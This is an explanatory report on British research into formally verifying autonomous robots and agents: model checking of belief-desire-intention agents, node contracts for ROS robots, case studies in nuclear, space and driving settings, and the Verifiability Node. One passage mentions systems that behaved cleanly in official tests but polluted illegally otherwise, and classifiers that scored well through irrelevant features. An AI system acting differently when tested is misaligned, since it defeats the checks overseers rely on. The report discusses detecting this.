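# Research programmes that followed the EPSRC Verifiable Autonomy project

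## What did the Verifiable Autonomy project do, and where did the work stand in 2019?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions with little or no human intervention. Examples include driverless cars, pilotless aircraft and robots for nuclear sites. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that such a system, or a model of it, meets a precisely stated requirement. A proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including those nobody thought to test. If the assumptions are sound, this makes proof attractive for machines that can hurt people.

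The Verifiable Autonomy project aimed to prove properties of the decisions that autonomous machines make. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, paid for it. Michael Fisher led the computer scientists at Liverpool, the lead partner; Sandor Veres led the control engineers at Sheffield; and Alan Winfield led the roboticists at the University of the West of England (UWE) in Bristol. According to UWE Bristol's *Verifiable Autonomy*, the Bristol team's job was to build robots that can behave ethically.

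The project ran from September 2014 to March 2019, according to the grant list in the University of Liverpool's *Michael Fisher*. Fisher's older list, in the university's *Projects*, gives 2018 as the final year, but he wrote it while the project was still running, so 2018 was presumably the planned end year.

The team had five objectives. It wanted alternatives to its one working method for proving properties of decision-making programs. It wanted to prove more kinds of properties, especially those involving probability and real time. It wanted to find out which ethical and legal requirements people would want to verify, and how to verify them. It planned to build demonstrators to judge whether formal verification was practical. It also wanted to develop reliable ways for a machine to learn skills, plans and potentially goals, along with verification techniques that could handle such learning.

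Learning was bound to be difficult to handle, because a proof about a program applies only to that program, and a machine that has learned a new plan since it was checked is running a slightly different one. How far the group's methods apply to machines that learn has been an open question ever since.

### Proving what an agent will choose

The team started from a method for BDI agents, which are decision-making programs written in terms of explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions so that anyone can inspect the reasons for their decisions afterwards. GWENDOLEN is a programming language for such agents, and AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) is a tool that checks them. Louise Dennis, Liverpool's research associate on the project, lists both in her CV, *L. A. Dennis*, among the systems she has worked on.

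AJPF is a program model checker. Model checking is an automatic form of formal verification that explores every reachable state of a model, and a program model checker does this directly on the program's code.

A made-up example shows the idea. A pilotless aircraft has two beliefs that its sensors can switch on and off: that its fuel is low, and that there is other traffic below it. One of its plans is to descend and land when fuel is low. Another is to hold its height when there is traffic below. The requirement is that it never chooses to descend while it believes there is traffic below. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, this comes out as

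G ( B traffic_below → ¬ descend )

where G means "at every moment", B means "the agent believes that", the arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not".

The model checker runs the agent through every sequence of beliefs it could receive. Two beliefs give four combinations at each step, so the checker follows all four, then the four that could come after each of those, and stops when it reaches only states it has already seen. Suppose the programmer forgot to make the landing plan conditional on clear air below. A tester who tried the two emergencies separately would see the right behaviour both times, but the model checker would reach the state in which both beliefs hold and the agent descends, and would report the run that led there. If the checker finds no run that violates the requirement, the requirement holds for the program.

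The computation required grows quickly because ten beliefs of this kind give 1,024 combinations at a single step and twenty give more than a million. This problem is known as state explosion.

The real applications were more demanding than this. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) describes several. Webster and co-workers wrote air-safety rules in temporal logic, with an extra operator for the agent's beliefs, and used AJPF to verify that an agent flying a pilotless aircraft follows the rules of the air as a pilot would. They then connected the verified agent to a flight simulator to observe it. Other researchers used a GWENDOLEN agent to drive a car in a platoon, a line of vehicles travelling close together. AJPF checked that the car joined and left the platoon safely and kept its distance, while Uppaal, a model checker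 for timed systems, checked the timing.

The project's ethical work included ETHAN, a BDI language for reasoning about ethical principles. AJPF can verify that an ETHAN agent chooses a plan only when every other available plan is ethically worse. Several other approaches had only sorted actions into ethical and unethical ones, which doesn't help a robot when every option is bad. The plans are compared using principles that the programmers supplied, and model checking cannot establish whether those principles are right.

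All of these results share a limit: the B in the properties stands for what the agent believes, which may be false. The aircraft in the example never descends while it *believes* there is traffic below. If a faulty sensor leads it to believe that the air is clear, it descends into the other aircraft even though the proof is correct. The proof also doesn't cover whether the aircraft carries out the agent's decisions. The agent may decide to hold its height while a jammed control surface brings the aircraft down.

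Luckcuck and colleagues describe robot software as usually having three layers. The bottom layer controls the hardware. The middle layer is a framework such as ROS, the Robot Operating System, in which separate programs called nodes exchange messages. The top layer makes the decisions. This layout explains the limits of an AJPF proof, which covers only the top layer and assumes that something below it turns raw sensor data into true-or-false statements for the agent to believe. The proof is a strong result for that layer because AJPF checks the agent's actual program rather than a separate model of it, but it doesn't directly establish anything about the robot as a whole.

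### From Liverpool to Manchester

Well before the grant ended, the Liverpool researchers had joined three larger programmes, each building robots for a different hazardous environment. RAIN, for nuclear sites, and ORCA, for offshore energy, both began in October 2017, and FAIR-SPACE, for space, followed in November. A University of Liverpool departmental list gives end dates of September 2021 for RAIN, February 2022 for ORCA and March 2021 for FAIR-SPACE. Another departmental list, *Verification Group*, dates the end of ORCA and FAIR-SPACE about a year earlier.

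In 2019 the Royal Academy of Engineering gave Fisher one of nine Chairs in Emerging Technologies, with ten years of support for work on "responsible autonomous systems". His award was worth £1.3 million, according to the University of Liverpool's *Professor Michael Fisher awarded prestigious Chair in Emerging Technologies*. The Academy promised in its announcement that his techniques would prove formally that a system's choices are the safest and most ethical in every case. The method described above can deliver much less, because its guarantees depend on what the agent believes and on what its programmers counted as safe or ethical.

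The group then moved from Liverpool to Manchester. Dennis became a senior lecturer at Manchester in 2020. Clare Dixon's Liverpool professorship ended in June 2020 (*Clare Dixon*), and she is now a professor at Manchester. Fisher had moved there by March 2021, when a job advertisement, the University of Manchester's *PDRA in “Verification of Trustworthy Autonomous Systems”, Computer Science, Manchester, UK* (2021), listed Manchester addresses for him and Dennis. The post was partly for the Verifiability Node, a national project on verifying autonomous systems.

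Others moved elsewhere, and the members turned the old Liverpool laboratory into the Autonomy and Verification Network so that they could keep working together. Fisher leads the network, which now spans Manchester, Nottingham, Aberdeen, and Modena and Reggio Emilia in Italy.

The Centre for Robotic Autonomy in Demanding and Long-lasting Environments (CRADLE) established the link with industry in May 2023. Marsh (2023) reported in *The University of Manchester launches new robotics research centre* that the university, the engineering company Jacobs and EPSRC had agreed to contribute £8.75 million over five years. In-kind contributions were to bring the total to £10 million, and the plan included 12 PhD students. In *Michael Fisher*, Fisher describes himself as CRADLE's academic lead and names the industrial partner as Amentum, which has replaced Jacobs. He also spends 40% of his time on secondment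 to the UK government, advising on robotics.

### The 2019 survey of the field

The three hub grants also funded a survey that Matt Luckcuck, Marie Farrell, Dennis, Dixon and Fisher, all still at Liverpool, published in September 2019. They asked what makes autonomous robots hard to specify and verify formally, which formalisms, tools and approaches researchers were using, and where those fell short.

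On 21 May 2018 they ran three searches on Google Scholar, for the formal modelling, specification and verification of (autonomous) robotic systems, and read the first five pages of results. They found 156 papers from 2007 to 2018 and judged 63 to be in scope. To be in scope, a paper had to concern a system that would eventually have some physical effect on the world. They also followed references from those papers for context, but based their statistics only on the 63.

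Luckcuck and colleagues divided the difficulties into external ones, which any robot faces whatever its design, and internal ones, which come from how engineers build the robot.

The main external difficulty is modelling the physical world. Some researchers had verified a robot's decisions and ignored its surroundings. Others had assumed static surroundings that the robot knows in advance, which is often unrealistic and makes no sense for a robot whose task is to map them. Probabilistic models handle uncertainty better, but the modeller still has to think of each behaviour and give it a probability. The underlying problem, which the survey calls the reality gap, is that no model is ever close enough to the world to guarantee that results carry over.

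The survey includes evidence that the gap may be manageable in places. Sotiropoulos and co-workers took 33 bugs from field tests of a robot and reproduced all but one in a crude simulation. Luckcuck and colleagues wondered whether crude formal models might do as well. They might, but reproducing known bugs is easier than showing that no others exist.

The work of Mitsch and co-workers seems more relevant. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion, to prove that a ground robot would not collide with fixed or moving obstacles. The tool did 85% of the proof steps automatically. They later allowed for imperfect sensors and generated monitors from the verified model, so that the running robot could detect when the model's assumptions no longer held. Using a monitor program to check a running system against a formal requirement is called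 runtime verification. It can't make the assumptions true.

The other external difficulty is providing evidence to regulators and the public. When regulators certify an ordinary aircraft, they assume a competent crew. Software that replaces the crew must also be certified, and the rules for that were still being developed. Regulators also care more about the evidence of safety than about the method behind it, so a proof has no special standing merely for being a proof. Robots for the home faced no strong certification requirements, so their makers had to earn trust some other way.

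The survey lists agents among the internal difficulties but is fairly favourable to them. It argues that putting the decisions into one component that can explain its reasoning helps with both verification and certification. Its authors had spent years building such agents, so they were not neutral, but the argument is reasonable.

Groups of robots are harder to verify than single robots because the state space grows very quickly as robots are added, and a proof for a swarm of *n* robots may not hold if one is added or removed. Partial failures can be worse than complete ones. In one study, a robot that worked normally except that its wheels would not turn held the whole swarm in place. The remaining internal difficulty is adaptation, since a robot in space or the deep ocean may have to reconfigure itself after a fault. The survey called for "vastly more work" on making that safe.

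Luckcuck and colleagues do not include machine learning in this list of internal challenges. They mention it afterwards as an example of what else might belong there, and call machine learning systems "notoriously difficult to formally verify". Their treatment may be brief partly because all three of their searches were for robotic systems, and so probably missed papers that proved something about a neural network on its own.

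Most authors described the robot as a set of states with transitions between them (33 papers) and wrote the requirements in temporal logic (27 papers). The survey's counts for each approach were as follows (one paper can appear more than once).

| Approach | Papers, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Model checking, including program model checking | 32 |
| Software frameworks with formal verification built in | 10 |
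| Two or more methods in combination | 8 |
| Theorem proving | 3 |
| Runtime verification | 3 |

AJPF accounted for four of the papers. Luckcuck and colleagues said model checking was popular because it is automatic and resembles exhaustive testing, which makes it easy to explain to people without a background in formal methods. Theorem provers take specialist skill. These are counts of published papers, so they don't show how well a method works on real robots. Luckcuck and colleagues also said it was unclear how effective the frameworks' built-in tools were in practice.

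The gaps they named were mostly practical:

- Developers resisted formal methods as a complicated extra step that added nothing to the product, and good tools were scarce.
- Models built for one tool rarely worked in another.
- Nobody had clear guidance on which method suited which robot.
- Few projects generated runnable code from a formal specification, and those that did often left it unclear how the code related to the specification.
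- Researchers seldom shared models, code or realistic case studies.

Several of these stemmed from the larger problem of verifying a whole robot. Luckcuck and colleagues concluded that no single formalism can capture every aspect of a robot, so verifying a whole one means using different methods for different parts and combining the results, which the group's later work calls heterogeneous verification. They found individual examples of this, including the car platoon, but no general way of doing it. They had already argued for combining methods in earlier work. The conclusion also follows fairly directly from the limits of an AJPF proof, which covers only the system's choices and leaves the sensors and motors to be verified by other means.

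Many of these difficulties remain. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) still lists modelling the environment, the reality gap, evidence for certification, systems that adapt, and combining results from different methods. The report, which came from a 2024 workshop that Dennis, Dixon and Fisher also attended, now includes learned components among the central problems.

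## How did the robotics hubs verify robots for space, nuclear sites and offshore work?

In 2017 the Liverpool group joined three hubs in a British public programme on robotics and AI for hazardous environments: FAIR-SPACE (space), RAIN (nuclear) and ORCA (offshore structures such as oil rigs, wind turbines and pipelines). The group worked on verification in all three hubs, which all helped to fund its main method.

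A robot for a nuclear store might contain software that recognises objects in camera images, a route planner, an agent that decides what to do next, and drivers for the motors. AJPF can check the agent. The planner may have too many states for a model checker but suit a theorem prover, and engineers would normally test the image software, particularly if it is a neural network. Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* that a proof usually applies to a simplified model of the component, whereas a test can run the real code but covers only the cases someone tries. They therefore favour using several methods on each component, a form of the heterogeneous verification that the 2019 survey had called for.

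Verifying different nodes by different methods creates a new problem, because a model-checking result for one node and 50 successful tests of another don't combine into a claim about the whole robot.

### Contracts between nodes

The group's solution is to give each node an assume-guarantee contract, which states that if the node's inputs meet one condition, its outputs will meet another. Work on this began in 2018, and the current version dates from August 2026. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, describe five steps for a robot built with ROS:

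1. Simplify the program. ROS can draw a graph of all the nodes and their connections, but it is often too large to work with. The engineer drops nodes from well-tested libraries, merges related ones, and adds anything that runs outside ROS, such as a BDI agent.
2. Write a contract for each remaining node in first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists". The group designed the ROS Contract Language (RCL) for this. An RCL contract also lists the topics (message channels) that carry the node's inputs and outputs.
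3. Combine the contracts, using rules of inference, to find out what the system as a whole guarantees.
4. Verify each node against its contract by whatever method suits it.
5. Generate runtime monitors. The group's tool VANDA translates the guarantees into programs that check the robot's messages as it runs.

Only the last step is fully automatic, and the engineer does the first three by hand.

The simplest rule, R1, covers nodes in a row. If each node's guarantee implies the next node's assumption, then whenever the first node's assumption holds, the last node's guarantee will eventually hold. For two nodes:

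A₁(i₁) → ◇G₁(o₁)  
A₂(i₂) → ◇G₂(o₂)  
o₁ = i₂  
G₁(o₁) → A₂(i₂)  
therefore A₁(i₁) → ◇G₂(o₂)

Here i and o are a node's inputs and outputs, A is its assumption, G is its guarantee and ◇ means "eventually". In the earlier aircraft example, G instead meant "at every moment". The first two lines mean that each node keeps its contract, and the third means that the first node's output is the second node's input. The fourth is the condition that links the two contracts.

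In an invented example, one node uses the distance to the nearest obstacle to choose a speed, and a second node turns that speed into a motor voltage. The first assumes that the distance isn't negative and guarantees a speed between 0 and 0.5 metres per second. The second assumes a speed between 0 and 0.8 metres per second and guarantees a voltage between 0 and 12. Any speed between 0 and 0.5 is also between 0 and 0.8, so the fourth line holds. It then follows from R1 that if the distance isn't negative, the voltage will eventually be between 0 and 12.

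If someone replaces the first node with a faster version that guarantees only a speed between 0 and 1, R1 gives no result, because a speed of 0.9 meets that guarantee but breaks the second node's assumption. The robot may still work, since the new node might never output a speed above 0.6 in practice, but its contract allows it to. The engineer can either establish a tighter guarantee for the first node or redesign the second to accept speeds up to 1. Even when R1 does give a result, it concerns only voltages and doesn't show that the robot stops before it hits anything, because neither contract covers that.

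"Eventually" also sets no deadline, so a voltage that arrives an hour late satisfies the conclusion. Luckcuck and colleagues chose the word because they had no precise timing constraints, and they suggest that engineers could add real-time limits later in development. Those limits would matter a great deal for a robot moving towards a drum of radioactive waste.

Three further rules cover a node that feeds several others (R2), several nodes that feed one (R3) and loops (R4). R3 assumes that a node's outputs stay available once produced, which the engineer has to ensure. The paper omits the soundness proofs on the grounds that the rules are simple. That seems fair for R1, but loops are harder, and the paper leaves part of their treatment to future work.

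A bigger gap is that there is usually no formal link between a contract and the verification of its node. An engineer reads the contract and decides what to test or prove. Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge this and consider such a link often difficult or impossible to establish. The conclusion about the whole robot is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for its least well-verified node.

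That node may well be a learned component, because the group expects engineers to test such components rather than verify them formally. Cardoso and colleagues give the example of a rover with a detection component, a planner and an agent. They proved the planner's contract with a theorem prover and also formally verified the agent's, but they left detection to testing because it might include learning. They then applied R1 twice to show that valid input to the detection component eventually leads to the shortest path to the goal. However, the planner and the agent both rely on the detection component, which has the weakest evidence, to have found the obstacles.

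Cardoso and colleagues wrote that a learning component "cannot be formally verified". That claim now looks too strong, because the 2026 workshop report by Farrell and colleagues describes an underwater vehicle whose developers carried out verification on the neural networks that interpret its sonar.

The runtime monitors, which act as a safety net, run in ROSMonitoring, an earlier tool from members of the group. It adds nodes that read the robot's messages and publish a warning when something breaks a guarantee. VANDA doesn't generate monitors for assumptions, because step 3 already checks the ones that other nodes should satisfy and running fewer monitors saves computation. But step 3 can't check assumptions about the environment, which are arguably the most worth monitoring, given the reality gap. Luckcuck and colleagues list assumption monitors as future work.

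### A rover in a simulated nuclear store

The main case study was a simulated Jackal, a small wheeled rover, patrolling a nuclear waste store. It had to visit 12 waypoints, take a radiation reading at each, and return to the entrance if the radiation was too high. The team assumed that the battery would last, and they reduced the ROS program to four nodes.

| Node | Guarantee | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
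| Localisation | Gives a single estimated position | Code review | The message format allows only one position at a time |
| Navigation | Reports arrival when the rover is at its destination | 47 simulated journeys | The rover stopped 21.4 cm from the goal on average |
| Agent | Inspects the waypoints in turn, and heads for the exit if radiation is dangerous | Model checking with AJPF | The properties held |
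| Radiation sensor | Labels readings under 120 green, from 120 to under 250 orange, and the rest red | Proof by hand | The properties held for a short model program |

The team used R3 to derive that the combined system will eventually meet the agent's guarantee if the rover has a single valid position and the radiation reading isn't negative. This wasn't a hard test of the rules, because the team only had to show that the agent would receive red, orange or green, which is true by the definition of the sensor's output.

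The navigation result is less clear than the paper suggests. The team set a tolerance of 25 cm in each of two directions and concluded from the average error that the node met its contract. But the contract applies to every journey, and the worst one ended 43 cm from the goal, when the tolerance allows at most about 35 cm, along the diagonal. Some of that may be localisation error, since the contract concerns the rover's estimated position and the team measured its true one. The paper also gives a standard deviation of 4 mm, which is impossible for 47 journeys that include errors of 8 cm and 43 cm. Perhaps it should be 4 cm.

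The team reported no fault in the rover but found a weakness in one of their own properties. The property was meant to require inspection of a particular waypoint, but the version they wrote for AJPF required only that the rover eventually inspect, without specifying the waypoint. A rover that skipped waypoint 4 could therefore satisfy it by inspecting waypoint 5. Because of this, they verified a second version about whether the agent believed it had done each inspection.

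The contract also doesn't seem to match the written requirements. The first requirement is that the rover keeps inspecting unless the radiation is red, but under the contract it also leaves at orange. Leaving early may be the better choice at a nuclear site. But a proof against the contract can't reveal the difference, so somebody has to check contracts against what people want.

The monitors added negligible time to the patrol, averaged over 30 runs. The team also wrote a second agent in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it met the same contract, so the rest of the argument could stay as it was. An engineer would still have to rewrite the Dafny code by hand for ROS.

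Luckcuck and colleagues went back to 56 papers from the 2019 survey to see how widely the approach might apply. They judged that it would suit the systems in 20 of the papers. Another 20 concerned swarms or other distributed systems with an unspecified number of members, which the rules can't yet handle.

### Grasping debris and exploring a grid

Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, verified a service spacecraft's robotic arm for clearing debris from orbit. The arm's software finds a good place to grip the nozzle of a spent rocket motor, then the arm grasps the motor and pulls it closer. The system was almost complete when verification began, so the team had to work out its formal requirements retrospectively. They wrote 20 of them in FRET, a NASA tool that translates restricted English into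 temporal logic.

The team used proof for five of the requirements and runtime monitors for eight, with some overlap. For the proofs, they wrote a Dafny model of the software that filters the camera data and chooses the grip, and Dafny completed the proofs automatically. But the arm runs on Python code. Dafny has no equivalent of the Python libraries involved, so the team wrote simplified versions. Dafny's proofs also use exact real numbers, whereas computers normally use rounded ones. The team changed the model so that a filter about to remove every data point would return the original data instead. This let them prove that the filter's output is never empty, but the result applies to the arm only if the Python code does something similar.

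The monitors worked from log files after each run. In simulation the system met the requirements. On a physical testbed, where one robot arm stood in for the spacecraft and another for the debris, it failed two of them at first. The arm's safety mode stopped it pulling the target the required 0.3 metres (the paper has centimetres in places, evidently by mistake), and the gripper couldn't always reach the required force of 180 newtons, which was its maximum. The team lowered the requirements to 0.2 metres and 100 newtons, and the system eventually passed. The new values may be adequate, but the pass is weaker evidence because they came from experiments and similar cases, and the paper doesn't analyse what a capture in orbit would need.

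A deliberate fault gave better evidence that the monitors worked. When the team cut the gripper's force to 40 newtons, the target slipped out, and the monitors for both requirements reported a violation.

Three requirements had neither a proof nor a monitor. One was that the target must be motionless before contact, which was met because the target was never set moving. Real debris often tumbles, and Farrell and colleagues accept that a deployed system would need some way to check that the target is still.

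*Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, by Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues, describes another robot, an inspection rover developed with formal methods from the start. A joint team from NASA's Ames Research Center and the British group invented the rover for the study. It explores a square grid, visits spots that are hotter than expected, avoids obstacles and recharges when necessary. The team identified 25 hazards, such as running out of battery, and wrote 28 requirements. They also changed the design in response, for example by adding a component to check that the map doesn't put an obstacle and the charging station in the same place.

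The team's model checker, Kind2, couldn't verify the planner's requirements on grids larger than 4×4. The team then used Event-B, a method based on theorem proving, to prove them for grids of any size. This meant replacing the planner with a more abstract model, which Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge may have reduced accuracy. The team combined the results in an assurance case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe.

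Luckcuck and colleagues later tried their contract rules on the same rover. The original study had verified that the battery never runs out, but the rules yielded only that the rover recharges fully when required. The results differ because the original team stated the battery requirement for the whole system and checked that the components' contracts implied it, whereas the rules start with the components and derive whatever follows. Starting with the components could reveal properties nobody had thought of, but it can also miss the most important one.

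*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) looks back on both robots and two other systems. It describes knowing which properties to specify as one of the biggest bottlenecks in formal methods. The skipped waypoint and the 180-newton grip are examples, since the first version of each requirement was wrong.

### Offshore robots that monitor their own certification

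A regulator certifies a robot for particular conditions, but an offshore robot wears out and its surroundings change. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, funded by ORCA, proposed in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that the robot should keep checking whether it is still within the limits of its certificate. They call this self-certification, although the robot can't issue itself a new certificate.

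In their design a BDI agent consults four models. The safety model contains the limits from the certification process, and the self model describes the robot's parts and their condition. The task model covers what the robot has to do, and the interaction model covers how it must communicate with people. Their example is a drone that must send its flight status to the operator at least once a second:

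□ ◇≤1 send(flightStatus, user)

where □ means "at every moment" and ◇≤1 means "within one second". Unlike the ◇ in R1, this does set a deadline. In the self model, the antenna counts as working if and only if the drone can both send and receive. Suppose the drone detects damage to the antenna. The agent comes to believe that the antenna isn't working, and a monitor warns it that the drone can no longer meet the requirement. The warning is premature, because an antenna that can send but not receive also counts as broken. The agent can therefore check whether sending still works, look for another way to continue safely, or make an emergency landing.

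Fisher and colleagues suggested using a model checker to verify that the agent responds safely whichever parts fail. This would cover combinations of failures that testers might miss, but only failures that the robot can detect. They had not yet built the proposed architecture, and they expected to write the first monitors by hand because extracting them automatically from long safety documents would be extremely complex.

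### Advice for the nuclear regulator

In 2021 Luckcuck, Fisher and Dennis, with co-authors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's civil nuclear regulator, published principles for autonomous systems in hazardous environments. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) quotes the recommendation that autonomous components "should be as transparent and verifiable as possible". Operators should also be able to see that the components deserve their trust.

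Luckcuck gave more practical advice the same year in a paper that set out five "recipes" for formal verification. The first is to put a robot's high-level decisions in a BDI agent so that engineers can verify them. The 2022 architecture follows this recipe and limits machine learning to narrower jobs such as classifying images. The agent and a second program, which composes explanations, both receive all the robot's information. An operator could ask why a rover went to waypoint C instead of waypoint B. A nuclear inspector could ask why the robot can't go to waypoint X. The agent would then evaluate the instruction to go there without carrying it out, and identify the safety rule that prevents it.

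This should appeal to a regulator, because it resembles questioning a human worker about the rules. But if a learned classifier mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the operator will get a clear but false explanation. Luckcuck and colleagues had not implemented the architecture when they published it.

None of these studies reports using a verified robot at a real site. The debris-grasping arm came closest, running on a laboratory testbed. Luckcuck and colleagues list applying the contract method to a larger, more complex system as future work.

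## What did the Verifiability Node set out to unify, and what did it deliver?

The group's contracts combine results for robots built with ROS. The Verifiability Node had the broader aim of creating a single framework to link the many kinds of models and verification methods that engineers use on autonomous systems. It was one of six research projects, called nodes (unrelated to ROS nodes), in the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. UKRI (UK Research and Innovation, EPSRC's parent body) invested £33 million in the programme. The other five nodes dealt with functionality, resilience, security, trust, and governance and regulation.

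Mohammad Mousavi, then at Leicester and later at King's College London, led the Node from its start in November 2020. Fisher was one of his two deputies, and the other members included Dennis and researchers at York, Sheffield, Leeds and Durham. The project was worth £3 million, according to the University of York's *Trustworthy Autonomous System*. Aarhus University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Verifiability* gives a duration of 42 months, which implies that the Node ended in April 2024. It may have run a little longer, since the Security Node began in the same month and ended on 31 October 2024, according to Lancaster University.

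### Reliability and beneficiality

*Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) argues that reliability, which tends to be enough for people to trust an ordinary machine, isn't enough for a machine that makes its own decisions. People also need to know whether its decisions are for their benefit, which the Node called beneficiality. The paper's example is the robot in the 1984 film *The Terminator*, which readily hurts people and would only be more dangerous if it were more reliable. Mousavi and colleagues think beneficiality could quickly become more important than reliability.

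Beneficiality depends partly on why a machine acts, so it is easiest to verify in a BDI agent. AJPF can check statements about an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions, so an engineer could use it to prove that an agent never adopts the goal of hurting someone. This proof would not rule out unintended harm, because an agent whose only goal is to clear a doorway might hurt the person standing in it.

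A neural network has no list of goals to check, and Mousavi and colleagues don't explain how to establish its beneficiality. One of their other examples suggests a partial answer. They mention real systems that secretly polluted more than the law allowed, which Mousavi and others had studied ways of detecting. The idea is to compare a system's behaviour in different runs. If a car is clean in the official test but dirty on a very similar drive, something is wrong, and nobody has to look inside the software to find out. This can reveal harmful behaviour, but only under conditions close to those that someone thought to compare. It also doesn't reveal a motive. (The example fits the Node's definition awkwardly, since the extra pollution harms the public and may even suit the driver.)

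A system can also behave well in tests for the wrong reasons. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) mentions AI systems that detected COVID-19 in X-rays with high accuracy by using irrelevant features of the data. The paper came from a workshop for the whole programme, and Mousavi was a co-author. It lists the specification of "black box" models as an open problem. Engineers could therefore verify some of the behaviour that beneficiality requires of a machine without explicit goals, but the Node offered no method for verifying the reasons behind that behaviour.

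### The framework and the store

The Node's plan included mathematical links between modelling languages, as well as verification techniques for physical systems, learned components and symbolic AI (AI with explicit knowledge and rules, such as a BDI agent). The researchers then meant to apply these to real machines and to people's interactions with them.

Suppose a robot that helps people get dressed must stop pulling within half a second of the person saying "stop". Meeting that limit depends on a neural network that recognises the word, an agent that decides to stop, and an arm whose motion engineers describe with differential equations. To prove that the robot meets the limit, engineers would have to connect models of all three.

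The researchers made such links mainly with Unifying Theories of Programming (UTP), which represents a program or model in any language as a logical formula. The formula relates what an observer could see before the program or model runs to what they could see during or after the run. Once two models are in this form, a researcher can prove claims involving both, such as that a detailed model does only what a more abstract one allows.

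Mousavi and colleagues counted a UTP treatment of mixed models, implemented in the theorem prover Isabelle, among the Node's results, but the two works they cite for it date from 2004 and 2016, well before the Node existed. They still listed defining the meaning of the Node's notations in Isabelle as a next step.

The researchers chose two shared cases, a firefighting drone and a robotic arm that helps people dress. They had combined several models of the dressing task, and they planned to add communication and interaction to the drone. Their overview doesn't mention a proof about either robot.

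The most ambitious part of the plan was a "verified autonomy store", modelled on app stores. A developer might submit a route planner, and the store would verify it before release. Users would download the planner with models of it, the properties it satisfies, the evidence for them, and details of the platforms and environments it suits. The store would verify each update automatically. Mousavi and colleagues hoped that developers would avoid much of the cost of verification by reusing components from the store.

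The details about environments would be crucial, because a proof that a planner works in a warehouse doesn't show that it works on a street. The store would also need something like contracts between its components.

The store doesn't seem to have been built. The Verifiability Node's *Vision* presents it as the successful outcome of research that would take about ten years, nearly three times the length of the grant. Around 2023 the TAS Verifiability Node was offering four separate tools on its home page instead:

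- HyConf, for testing whether physical systems under software control conform to their models
- RoboTool, for drawing and checking models of robots
- MCAPL, the framework that includes AJPF
- ROSMonitoring, the runtime monitoring tool for ROS

These tools help developers do their own verification, whereas the store was supposed to spare them much of that work. At least one of them, MCAPL, also predates the Node.

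### A car at a road junction

The Manchester group's work in the Node was mainly on high-level decisions about ethics and regulations, according to the Autonomy and Verification Network. *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle* (Alves, Dennis and Fisher, 2021) studied whether an agent could follow three of the UK Highway Code's 14 rules for road junctions. Rule 170 tells drivers to watch for other road users, give way to pedestrians who have started to cross, and wait for a safe gap. Rule 171 requires them to stop at a stop sign, and rule 172 to give way to traffic on the main road at a give-way sign.

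The team first translated the rules into temporal logic. Part of rule 170 became

□ ( watch(AV, JC, RU) ∧ cross(RU, JC) → give-way(AV, JC) )

where AV is the vehicle, JC the junction, RU a road user and ∧ means "and". In words, whenever the vehicle is watching the junction and a road user is crossing it, the vehicle gives way.

A mistake in the formula for rule 172 is another example of how hard it is to get specifications right. The formula has an "and" where the accompanying explanation has "when", so it literally requires the car to be entering the junction at every moment. This probably didn't affect the later results, because the team wrote the properties for the model checkers separately.

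The team then used two model checkers. Uppaal checked a timed model of the design, with separate parts for the car, junction, sign, road users and gap in the traffic. AJPF checked an agent written in GWENDOLEN, with the junction simplified to a grid of nine squares.

| Level | Properties | Example | Size of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design (Uppaal) | 18 | While a road user is crossing, the car has not entered the junction | Up to three road users; at most 0.01 seconds |
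| Program (AJPF) | 12 | If the agent enters, it doesn't believe there is a road user in the way | 703 states; 6 to 10 seconds per property |

All 30 properties held. The two examples complement each other because the Uppaal property covers where the road users are in the model and the AJPF property covers what the agent believes. But the team ran the two checks independently and didn't prove that the program behaves as the design does. The design's time limits, for example, have no counterpart in the program. The Uppaal example can also hold only if no pedestrian in the model steps out after the car has entered, although real pedestrians sometimes do.

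Some of the 30 properties establish very little. One is that whenever the car looks, a road user is either crossing or away from the junction, which must be true because these are the only options in the model. Two more repeat this for two and three road users.

The AJPF property for rule 171 has a more serious problem. It was meant to show that once the agent believes it has stopped at the sign, it pursues the goal of entering under rules 170 and 171, but the team left out the "at every moment" operator at the front. On the usual reading of temporal logic, the condition then applies only at the start of the run, before the car has stopped, so the property holds whatever the agent does later. Adding the operator should make the property fail, because the agent also records that it has stopped at a give-way sign but adopts a different goal there. Other properties are more informative, including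 one that the agent never enters the junction while it believes the junction is busy.

Alves and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. They didn't model speed, steering or collision avoidance, and they invented the time limits because the Highway Code has none. They concluded that the three rules were detailed enough to program with some adaptation. Other rules will be harder to program. Abeywickrama and colleagues point to rule 163, which tells an overtaking driver to move back to the left as soon as possible without cutting in, an instruction people learn to interpret through practice.

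Even "safe gap" is simplified in the study, where the agent is told whether there is one. In a real car, another component, quite possibly a learned one, would have to estimate the speed and distance of the traffic.

### A smart home with explicit values

Another Manchester study, *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021), comes closer to verifying beneficiality. It considers machines that make ethical choices using values people have given them. This is difficult because the right values change with the situation.

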